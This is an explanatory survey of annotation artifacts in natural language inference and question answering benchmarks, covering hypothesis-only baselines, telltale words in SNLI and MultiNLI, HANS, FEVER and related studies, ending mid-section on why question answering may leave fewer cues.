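# Annotation artifacts in question answering and natural language inference benchmarks

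## What are annotation artifacts, and how are they detected?

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people wrote or labelled the examples, and that makes it possible to predict the right answer without the reasoning the dataset's designers intended. The best-known cases are in natural language inference, where one of the two sentences in an example is often enough to guess its label. It is less clear whether question answering datasets have artifacts to the same degree.

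### Benchmarks and the people who write them

A benchmark is a standard test for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together represent some phenomenon. For instance, grade-school word problems scored by exact match represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. Older benchmarks have two main parts, a training set and a test set. Developers fit a model to the training set, including its answers, and then score it on the test set, whose answers they hold back.

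Filling both parts takes many examples, and for most of the 2010s these usually came from crowdsourcing, which means paying large numbers of people small sums over the internet to write or label them. To build SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid workers $9 an hour to spend four minutes on each Wikipedia paragraph, typing up to five questions about it and highlighting each answer in the text. They collected 107,785 question-answer pairs. Language models now write some examples too, and 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed contain model-generated items.

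Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed each worker the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, one definitely false. The instructions included a worked example. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." a worker could write:

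- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral** (left open): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Since every premise yields one hypothesis per label, the three labels are almost equally common. A program that always gives the most common label is right on 34.3% of the SNLI test set, which is called the majority baseline. Only the part of a score above this baseline can come from information in the examples.

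Question answering has more formats. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) sorts the datasets by four answer formats and illustrates all four with the same sentence of evidence, "Einstein was born in 1879."

| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Span extraction | When was Einstein born? | "1879", selected from the passage |
| Multiple choice | When was Einstein born? (a) 1879 (b) 1880 | (a) |
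| Yes/no | Was Einstein born in 1880? | No |
| Free-form answer | When was Einstein born? | "1879", which the system generates itself |

Task formats overlap. Rogers and colleagues note that span extraction amounts to multiple choice among all the spans in the passage, though nobody had to write the wrong options. Yes/no questions belong to a wider group whose answers come from a short fixed list, and in that respect they closely resemble NLI.

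### Artifacts and shortcuts

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced the term "annotation artifacts" in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), where they conjectured that the framing of the writing task affects the language workers choose. For example, the sample entailment in the SNLI instructions contains the words "animals" and "outdoors", and *animal* and *outdoors* are among the five words most strongly associated with the entailment label in the finished corpus. These words don't make any individual hypothesis wrong, so someone who checks examples one at a time will not notice that the corpus as a whole leans towards certain kinds of entailment.

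Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They assume that in a genuine test of language understanding no single word carries information about the label, so that the examples containing *outdoors* should divide evenly among the three labels. They then model a writer's bias, in the simpler case of two equally common labels, as a habit of rejection. Whenever a candidate example pairs a certain word with the label the writer does not associate with it, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws another. Among the finished examples with that word, the favoured label has a share of

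1 / (2 − *r*)

which is one half when *r* is 0 and climbs to 1 as *r* does. To decide whether an observed share *p̂*, over *n* examples containing the word, departs from the expected share *p*₀, they compute

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

If *r* is 0.2, a mild bias, the favoured label's share is about 0.56. Over 100 examples, *z* is around 1.1, which could easily be luck, but over 10,000 it is around 11, which is too large to be luck. Collecting more data in the same way therefore does not change the bias, but makes it easier for a model to learn. Applied to SNLI, the test flags even bland words like *for* and *to*, which are associated with the neutral label.

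The test rests on a demanding assumption. In film reviews, the word "amazing" correlates with praise, and a company that only wants to sort its reviews would have good reason to use that correlation. Gardner and colleagues still count it as spurious because a competent reader does not judge a review by one word. Whether a correlation is a defect therefore depends partly on what the benchmark is for.

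A shortcut is a rule that lets a model get benchmark items right without the ability the designers want to test. A given model may or may not use that rule, whereas an artifact is a property of the data and is there even if no model is ever trained on them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between "shortcut opportunities" in a dataset and the decision rule a network learns.

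In a recent experiment, only models fine-tuned on a benchmark came to depend on an artifact in its data, though the artifact was available to every model tested. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark in which a model must find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. The benchmark's builders had planted the errors themselves, and in one group of 311 runs their method left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time in that group. Xu and Gao moved this cue by adding task-related reasoning after the error. Models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, and that had scored almost 100%, lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points.

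### Why a random split hides the problem

Designers usually split their examples into training and test sets at random, or nearly so. Testing on separate examples helps catch a model that has only memorised its training set, but not one that relies on artifacts, because a cue that runs through the whole collection appears in both sets.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, so that test could not reveal that it had learned location rather than shape. When the shapes appeared in other corners, its accuracy fell to chance.

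Bowman and colleagues took some care to let each caption appear in only one part of SNLI. But every part relied on the same instructions and the same pool of workers, so a habit of phrasing in the training set also appears in the test set.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models do better when the same people write the training and test questions. They split datasets by writer, so that nobody who wrote test questions had written any of the training questions. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, the accuracy of BERT (a pretrained language model from Google) was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split for all five groups of held-out writers. Each group had only some 40 to 130 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are unreliable. A second experiment strengthens the case that shared authorship matters. When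 Geva and colleagues moved a fraction of a prolific writer's questions into the training set, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose quickly, which would be odd if the questions were simply hard. On CommonsenseQA, also multiple choice, the drops were less regular, and on the NLI dataset MultiNLI the effect was weak. MultiNLI has 380 writers and some 400,000 examples, compared with 84 writers and about 5,500 examples for OpenBookQA.

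### Withholding part of the input

The standard way to detect artifacts is the partial-input baseline, a model trained or tested with part of each example withheld. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps, to which the last line below adds the comparison that gives the result its meaning:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, for instance the hypothesis.
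2. Remove the rest from every example, in the training set and the test set alike.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains of the training set.
4. Score it on what remains of the test set.
5. Compare the score with the majority baseline, or with random guessing.

In NLI this is the hypothesis-only baseline. Question answering has question-only and passage-only baselines, and multiple-choice tasks have a choices-only baseline, in which the model receives the answer options but not the question.

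The retraining in the third step matters because a model trained on whole examples may do badly on half of one just because the input is unfamiliar, and its low score would then be weak evidence about the data. Deleting text can also be awkward where a system expects both a question and a passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) avoided this problem by corrupting the unwanted part instead. They assigned questions to passages at random, or replaced a passage with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it.

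Many newer benchmarks have no training set, so designers can instead prompt an existing model with part of the input. On the medical image questions of *MedQA-MM* (2026), 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.63% with the full input and 53.96% with the text alone. A high score on partial input can have two explanations, since the model may be following a cue in the benchmark or may have learned the answer in earlier training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by dividing the test set into five portions, training a text-only model on four and scoring it on the fifth, then repeating this so that each portion is scored once. On VSI-Bench, whose questions about videos follow templates, this training raised the score of the language model Qwen2-7B from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video. On MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark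 of questions about images, the training did not raise the score, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. GPT-4o's success on MMMU therefore comes mostly from prior knowledge and should not be attributed to annotation artifacts.

Language models can also produce artifacts when they write hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) had three language models write SNLI-style hypotheses, and hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86 to 96% accuracy on them. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) suggests, as one possible reason, that language models copy features of the examples in their prompts.

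A score well above the majority baseline shows that the retained part of the input contains cues to the answer. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) note in *Beyond Leaderboards* that the score does not identify these cues. Researchers usually look for them next by counting words or reading examples by hand. The score also does not show whether a model given the full input uses the cues.

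A premise-only or hypothesis-only baseline that scores near chance does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together determine the label. Neither word predicts the label alone, so both baselines fail, but a model that sees the full input can reach 100% accuracy from the code words without understanding either sentence.

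### The share recovered

Majority baselines differ from one benchmark to the next, so raw partial-input scores are hard to compare. A rough common scale is the share recovered:

share recovered = (partial-input score − chance) / (full-input score − chance)

Chance is the majority baseline or the score from random guessing. For SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues report 67.0% for a simple classifier without the premise, 34.3% for the majority baseline and 86.5% for the best full-input model they tested, which gives

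(67.0 − 34.3) / (86.5 − 34.3) = 32.7 / 52.2 ≈ 63%

The classifier without the premise achieved 63% of the full-input model's improvement over chance. This does not mean that the full-input model got 63% of its right answers by a shortcut.

The share recovered is this reference's own calculation, not an established measure, and it has several weaknesses. It often compares two different models, as it does here. This seems to matter little for SNLI, since Feng and colleagues used BERT for both scores, 70.10% and 88.28%, which give a share of about 66%. It matters more for the part of the Children's Book Test that asks for a name missing from a sentence, with ten candidates. Kaushik and Lipton's question-only results there give shares of 76% with a weak model and 63% with a stronger one. Metrics also vary. Span extraction often gives partial credit for overlapping words, which is not quite the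 same as accuracy on three labels.

The formula misleads most when the full-input model performs near chance. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists an NLI dataset about pronouns on which the best full-input result was 49.5%, while the majority baseline and the hypothesis-only model both scored 49.95%. The share recovered is zero, but this is not evidence that the dataset is free of artifacts, because no model had learned the task. If the hypothesis-only model had scored one percentage point higher, the share would have been about minus 220%. On another dataset in the paper, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published full-input result, 86.57% to 80.6%, for a share of roughly 139%.

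With these reservations, the same measure can work for both tasks. SNLI's workers knew which label they were writing for, while SQuAD's workers saw only a paragraph. Does this make question answering less exposed to artifacts, and if so, in which formats?

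## How much of natural language inference can be solved from the hypothesis alone?

A classifier given only the hypothesis correctly labels about two thirds of SNLI's test examples and a little over half of MultiNLI's, compared with about a third for guessing. On some other NLI datasets, it does no better than guessing. An early sign of the problem came from a different task, choosing the ending of a story.

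### Story endings

In the Story Cloze task, a system reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he admits that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending she finds this charming and gives him another chance, and in the wrong one John is happy about the rejection. To try to prevent giveaways, the task's designers had the same worker write both endings to a story, so that one writer's style could not mark the right answer, and required each ending to sound realistic by itself. They also tried nine baselines, all of which scored close to chance.

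Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless got 72.4% of the answers right without looking at the stories, against 50% for guessing. The best system at the time was only 2.3 points ahead. Their classifier used an ending's length, its sequences of four characters, and its sequences of up to five words, with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by the names of their parts of speech. Judging endings one at a time, the classifier was right 64.5% of the time. With only the word sequences, which hide most of what an ending is about, it was still right 61.2% of the time. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a noun, while right endings contained more adjectives and more uses of "and".

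The same people wrote both the right and wrong endings, so the differences in style must come from what they were asked to write. Better instructions may reduce these differences. COPA, a set of 1,000 commonsense questions, required its writers to be brief and avoid names and slang, and a classifier using the same style features reached only 53.2% accuracy on it. But Schwartz and colleagues point out that COPA's smaller size may explain part of that low score.

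### Telltale words in SNLI and MultiNLI

SNLI's workers had a similar assignment, since a third of their captions had to be false. Gururangan and colleagues looked for the effects by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MultiNLI's "matched" test examples, which come from the same genres as the training set, and 52.3% on the "mismatched" ones, which come from other genres. Always guessing the most common label would score 35.4% and 35.2% on the two MultiNLI sets. The best full-input model they tested improved on such guessing by a larger margin, and fastText achieved about 63% of that improvement on SNLI, 44% on the matched examples and 41% on the mismatched ones.

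To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, here called a class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together. The denominator is the probability expected if the two were unrelated, in which case the PMI is zero. With three equally common labels, a word that appears with only one of them has a PMI of log 3, the maximum. Rare words can reach this maximum by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts first, which favours words that occur often.

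| Label | Some of the telltale words in SNLI | Likely writing habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, outside, animal, instrument, least | Replace something specific with something general, or an exact number with "at least" |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | Add a detail that the premise leaves open |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, tv, cat | Deny the premise, or describe an incompatible activity |

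The words on the list are ones that people working quickly would plausibly write. "Sleeping" contradicts nearly any premise because someone who is asleep is not doing whatever the photograph shows. "Cat" is probably on the list because many of the photographs show dogs.

The worked example in SNLI's instructions may have influenced more than crowd workers' use of "animals" and "outdoors". Its neutral hypothesis ends in a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", and such clauses are typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses. Its contradiction mentions a couch, and 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions in the portion of SNLI that *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* analysed. This is only suggestive, because a couch is an obvious thing to mention when contradicting a picture taken outdoors.

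No single word predicts the label for much of the dataset. Among the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI, none appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's score must come from many small cues. The length of the hypothesis is one such cue. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers often made an entailment by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

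Phrases add to the cues from single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, collected patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur at least 50 times in the training set. For example, 96.4% of SNLI hypotheses with "in this picture" are entailments, and 85.2% of those with "video games" are contradictions. When they removed every training example containing a pattern that goes with one label more than 80% of the time, 67.4% of the training set remained, so about a third of the examples contain at least one strong cue. Only 4.0% remained when they lowered the threshold to 50%, but many of the patterns at that level are weak cues, since chance is 33%.

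### How far models depend on the cues

To test whether models that see both sentences use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had not. They then trained three leading NLI models in the normal way and scored them on each subset. The best model, DIIN, got 93.4% on SNLI's Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched test set, it got 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. Liu and colleagues later scored newer models on the same Hard examples from SNLI.

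| Model | Full SNLI test set | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 82.7% |

The gap alone does not quite establish Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely heavily on artifacts. A model that followed exactly the same cues as fastText would get every Hard example wrong, so DIIN's score of 72.7% means it was often using the premise. Some Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts, because any classifier, including fastText, is more likely to get ambiguous or mislabelled examples wrong.

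A training experiment by Liu and colleagues is better evidence. They trained the NLI model InferSent on two reduced versions of SNLI, both 43.8% of the original size and with the same mix of labels. One was a random sample, and the other contained no pattern that goes with a label more than 70% of the time. They tested both models on hypotheses whose patterns all point to the wrong label. The model trained on the random sample got 56.0% of these right, and the model trained without strong patterns got 61.5%. On hypotheses whose patterns all point to the right label, removing the strong patterns from training lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 86.4%. The cues in the training data therefore change what a model learns. But the improvement on the misleading examples is modest, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* cites a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger in which NLI models took account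 of the premise in practice.

Deleting the Easy examples would not rid the dataset of artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no", which would leave the word mostly in entailments and neutral hypotheses and make it a cue for those labels. Easy examples also contain real inferences that a model needs to learn, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

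### Ten datasets compared

SNLI and MultiNLI were collected the same way, so their results don't show whether NLI in general has this problem. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets, which they sorted into three groups. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. In "judged" datasets, an automatic procedure produced the sentence pairs and people labeled them. In "recast" datasets, a program converted examples from another language task into NLI, with little human involvement. The network's accuracies on nine of the ten datasets are below. The MultiNLI figures are for its development set because its test labels are not public.

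| Group | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 69.00% | 34.28% | 34.72 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI (matched) | 55.52% | 35.45% | 20.07 |
| Judged | JOCI | 62.61% | 57.26% | 5.35 |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 85.27% | 85.27% | 0 |
| Judged | SICK | 56.87% | 56.87% | 0 |
| Judged | MPE | 42.40% | 42.40% | 0 |
| Recast | SPR | 86.57% | 65.44% | 21.13 |
| Recast | FN+ | 61.11% | 57.48% | 3.63 |
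| Recast | DPR | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0 |

The model also beat the majority baseline on the tenth dataset, SciTail, which comes from science exam questions. That makes six out of ten.

Both elicited datasets show large gains, which suggests that asking people to write for a label contributes to the problem. It doesn't seem to be the only cause, because SPR's gain is slightly larger than MultiNLI's even though nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a label. The other datasets here show small gains or none, and Poliak and colleagues wrote that they saw no general trend by method of construction.

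However, the cues in SPR are different. Its hypotheses come from templates about the participants in an event, such as whether they were aware of it or had feelings. The model correctly accepted "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", as anyone would without reading the premise. The model has learned a regularity of the world, and Poliak and colleagues accept that using it is not strictly wrong. Even so, many of SPR's examples do not test inference from a premise. SPR therefore does little to undermine the idea that writing hypotheses to fit a label produces artifacts, but it is good evidence that a dataset can fail a hypothesis-only test without such writing.

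In FN+, the premises are ordinary sentences, and software made the hypotheses by replacing a word in each one. Some replacements that change the meaning also break the grammar, as when "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses and found that the model seemed to use grammaticality as a cue. Of 50 hypotheses it had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

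On ADD-1, SICK, MPE and DPR, the model gave every example the most common label, so it did no better than the baseline. These are the four smallest of the ten datasets, with between 3,400 and 10,000 examples each, while the other six all have at least 25,000. Some of the four may therefore contain artifacts that the model had too little data to learn. Word counts suggest that dataset size is not the only reason for the model's failure, though. In MPE, the words most typical of a label usually go with it only 50 to 67% of the time, whereas "sleeping" in SNLI goes with contradiction 88% of the time.

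### Hypotheses written by language models

In Proebsting's experiment, the hypotheses that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote shared some cues with the hypotheses that human workers wrote for SNLI. A BERT classifier trained only on the workers' hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain these cues more consistently than the workers' do. The classifier scored 70% on Llama 2's hypotheses and 65% on Mistral's, so the resemblance varied by model.

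GPT-4 had not simply reproduced SNLI from memory. The average word overlap between its hypotheses and the human-written ones for the same premise and label was 0.20, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical sets of words).

The language models also repeated phrases far more than people do. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the valid contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool," but "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. A classifier that looked for only ten words got more than 60% of the labels right in each model's dataset, while a ten-word classifier barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. Proebsting and her co-author agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI.

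Some of the repetition may be due to the set-up. The experiment used only one prompt, and the models handled each premise separately, so nothing in GPT-4's input showed that it had already used the swimming pool thousands of times. SNLI's workers, by contrast, could read advice against reusing the same sentence. All three models also date from 2023, and the experiment did not filter their output.

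A newer dataset seems to have avoided the problem, though the evidence is limited. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores between 21 and 29 for two models, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. (F1 combines how many of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label.) The same models scored between 77 and 88 when given both sentences. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" scores about 17, so a score in the twenties can mean that the model mostly gave one answer. Both are general-purpose models built on Google's Gemma. Unless such a model trains on the dataset's hypotheses, it cannot learn which words go with which label, and it may miss cues that a trained classifier would find.

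### Arguments and factual claims

The same fault occurs in other tasks whose examples combine two or more pieces of text. In argument reasoning comprehension, a system receives a claim and a reason for it, and must choose between two "warrants", which are assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

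*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded from the poor results of early models that looking at words and phrases would not be enough to solve the task. BERT then reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% that people without training achieve. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT could reach 71% from the two warrants alone. Since guessing gets 50%, this is about 79% of BERT's gain over guessing. One cue was the word "not", which appears in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples. That warrant is the right one in 61% of those cases.

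Niven and Kao attributed the remaining six points to further cues in the reasons and claims, because adding the reason raised BERT's best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. This sum is not very convincing because it uses the best of 20 runs, and the median score fell from 67.5% to 57.4% when BERT also received the reason.

Their other experiment is much stronger. For each test example, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. Every warrant is then right once and wrong once, so a model can't beat chance using the warrants alone. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 53% at best on this version and about 50% in a typical run. The 2017 paper came close to the same discovery. It reported that models could no longer beat guessing when such mirrored copies were added to the training set, but took this as a sign of how hard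 the task was. Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the copies had removed the cues.

Fact verification has a similar problem. In FEVER, a widely used dataset, the task is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone and got 61.7% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 33.3%. People had written FEVER's false claims by altering existing ones, often by adding a negation, so phrases such as "did not", "failed to" and "yet to" strongly predict that the evidence refutes the claim.

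BERT's score could also be explained by its earlier training on Wikipedia, which might have taught it which claims were true. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. The scores were 57.3% and 54.1%, so the knowledge in the word representations accounts for little of the result. Models do considerably better with evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scores 88.93% with evidence and 61.50% without it, so the share recovered is about 51%.

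Schuster and colleagues also built a balanced test set, in which each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. They had to invent facts to do this. For the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, for example, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that both make him American. BERT's accuracy was 58.3% on the pairs they wrote, compared with 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. Artifacts may not explain the whole drop, because the new pairs also contradict what BERT is likely to have learned about the world. When they reweighted the training examples so that the telltale phrases no longer predicted a label, accuracy on the new pairs rose only to 61.6%.

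### A shortcut that needs both sentences

A hypothesis-only test cannot detect some shortcuts. Feng and colleagues created one artificially by planting code words in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues noticed one that occurs naturally. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the correct label is usually "entailment".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied three rules of this sort and counted how many MultiNLI training examples support each rule and how many contradict it. Under each rule, the model assumes that a premise entails certain hypotheses. The counts overlap because each rule is a special case of the one above it.

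| Rule | The premise entails... | Where it fails | For / against in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." does not entail "The actor danced." | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." does not entail "The artist slept." | 1,004 / 58 |

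The first rule is right in 89% of the cases it applies to. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle these by keeping the first rule and learning a second one about negation.

To test whether models had learned the rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The team trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four almost always answered "entailment". On the pairs where that was wrong, BERT's accuracy averaged about 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent examples, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT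 always answered "entailment" when the subject and object had changed places, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

The sentences are harder than they look. Crowdworkers labeled 76% of a sample correctly, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailment examples (75%) and non-entailment examples (77%), but the models' mistakes were nearly all in one of these two categories, as expected if they were following the rules.

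HANS shows that a model can do well on MultiNLI without learning that word order affects who did what. It does not show that the rules it tests explain the models' high MultiNLI scores. Only about 2,400 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples (0.6%) have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. A looser version of the rule, in which more overlap makes entailment more likely, could affect many more examples, but McCoy and colleagues did not measure that.

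"Right for the Wrong Reasons" attributes the models' failures on HANS mostly to their training data, since other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI's training set enabled BERT and two of the other models to do very well on HANS. The fourth model, which ignores word order, still failed where the order matters. Learning from some templates did not always carry over to others. In one experiment, the extra training examples included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, but none that did. BERT then got 0% on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

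## Why might question answering leave fewer cues to the answer?

SNLI's workers knew which label each hypothesis had to fit, and many of the dataset's cues seem to come from this. People who write questions usually work differently, so there is some reason to expect fewer cues in question answering. Four differences could matter:

1. A question writer usually has no label to write for.
2. An answer usually belongs to one question, whereas all the examples in an NLI dataset share two or three labels.
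3. Some questions come from people who did not know the answer.
4. Asking questions is an everyday activity, so it needs no artificial instructions.

No single paper seems to make the whole argument. Researchers have made parts of it, mostly while writing about particular datasets or pursuing other aims. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) come closest to a general statement in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* They recommend question answering over NLI for new datasets "in almost all cases", mainly because a model can learn more from each example when there are more possible answers. When they compare the two formats, they mention bias only as a difficulty in converting questions into NLI examples, since someone then has to come up with useful false statements.

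### Writing to fit a label

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the problem in SNLI with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the contradiction, a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A reader can make a good guess at the label without seeing the premise, because people who need a false statement often add a negation. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

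Information theory offers a way to measure how much a hypothesis gives away. The mutual information between the hypothesis *H* and the label *L* is

*I*(*H*; *L*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *l*) × log₂ [ *p*(*h*, *l*) / ( *p*(*h*) × *p*(*l*) ) ]

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and labels. The ratio in the brackets is the one in the PMI formula, so mutual information is an average PMI, here for whole sentences instead of words. It is zero only if

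*p*(*h* | entailment) = *p*(*h* | neutral) = *p*(*h* | contradiction)

for every hypothesis *h*. In other words, workers would have to write each sentence equally often under all three labels. This is very unlikely with SNLI's instructions, because each label calls for a different change to the premise.

The 67% accuracy of fastText puts a lower limit on the mutual information in SNLI. Fano's inequality, a standard result, relates a classifier's error rate to the uncertainty that remains about the label. For three equally common labels and an error rate of 33%, it gives

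*I*(*H*; *L*) ≥ log₂ 3 − *h*(0.33) − 0.33 × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.58 − 0.91 − 0.33 = 0.34 bits

where *h*(0.33) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 33%. Identifying the label takes 1.58 bits, so the hypothesis supplies at least a fifth of what a model needs.

SQuAD workers had no label to fit, but they did have an answer in mind when they wrote a question. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) classifies datasets by whether the input or the output came first. It puts SQuAD among those where the answer came first, because workers wrote questions to go with a piece of text. In Natural Questions, which Google built from search queries, the question came first, so the paper lists question answering as a mixed case. It does not classify SNLI, but SNLI's labels came before its hypotheses, so by the same criterion it belongs with SQuAD.

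Jin and colleagues expect it to matter whether the question or the answer comes first. Someone who asks a question need not know who will answer it or how, so you could replace either person without affecting the other. When the answer comes first, the wording of the question can depend on it. Jin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 published results on training with unlabelled data and about 30 on adapting models to new kinds of text, and found a pattern consistent with this account. However, neither set of results is about artifacts. The independence they describe is also not statistical, so a question can predict its answer even if nobody wrote it with that answer in mind.

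Some question writers do get something like a label. For SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, workers had to write questions that were unanswerable from the passage, which is much like writing a neutral hypothesis. Someone who deliberately writes a wrong option for a multiple-choice dataset is in the same position as someone who writes a contradiction. *SocialIQA* (2019), a dataset about social situations, reduced this problem by taking some wrong options from people's correct answers to a different question about the same situation. These resembled the right answers in style much more closely than deliberately wrong ones did.

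Unlike SNLI's writers, SQuAD's writers were not assigned a label, but this difference does not hold for all question answering. It also can't explain much by itself, since SQuAD's writers knew the answer just as SNLI's writers knew the label.

### Three labels or many answers

Someone who writes the question "What is the woman selling?" about the same premise knows that the answer is bamboo sticks, but the question doesn't make that easy to guess. A reader without the premise can tell that the answer is something people sell, but flowers or fruit would be more sensible guesses.

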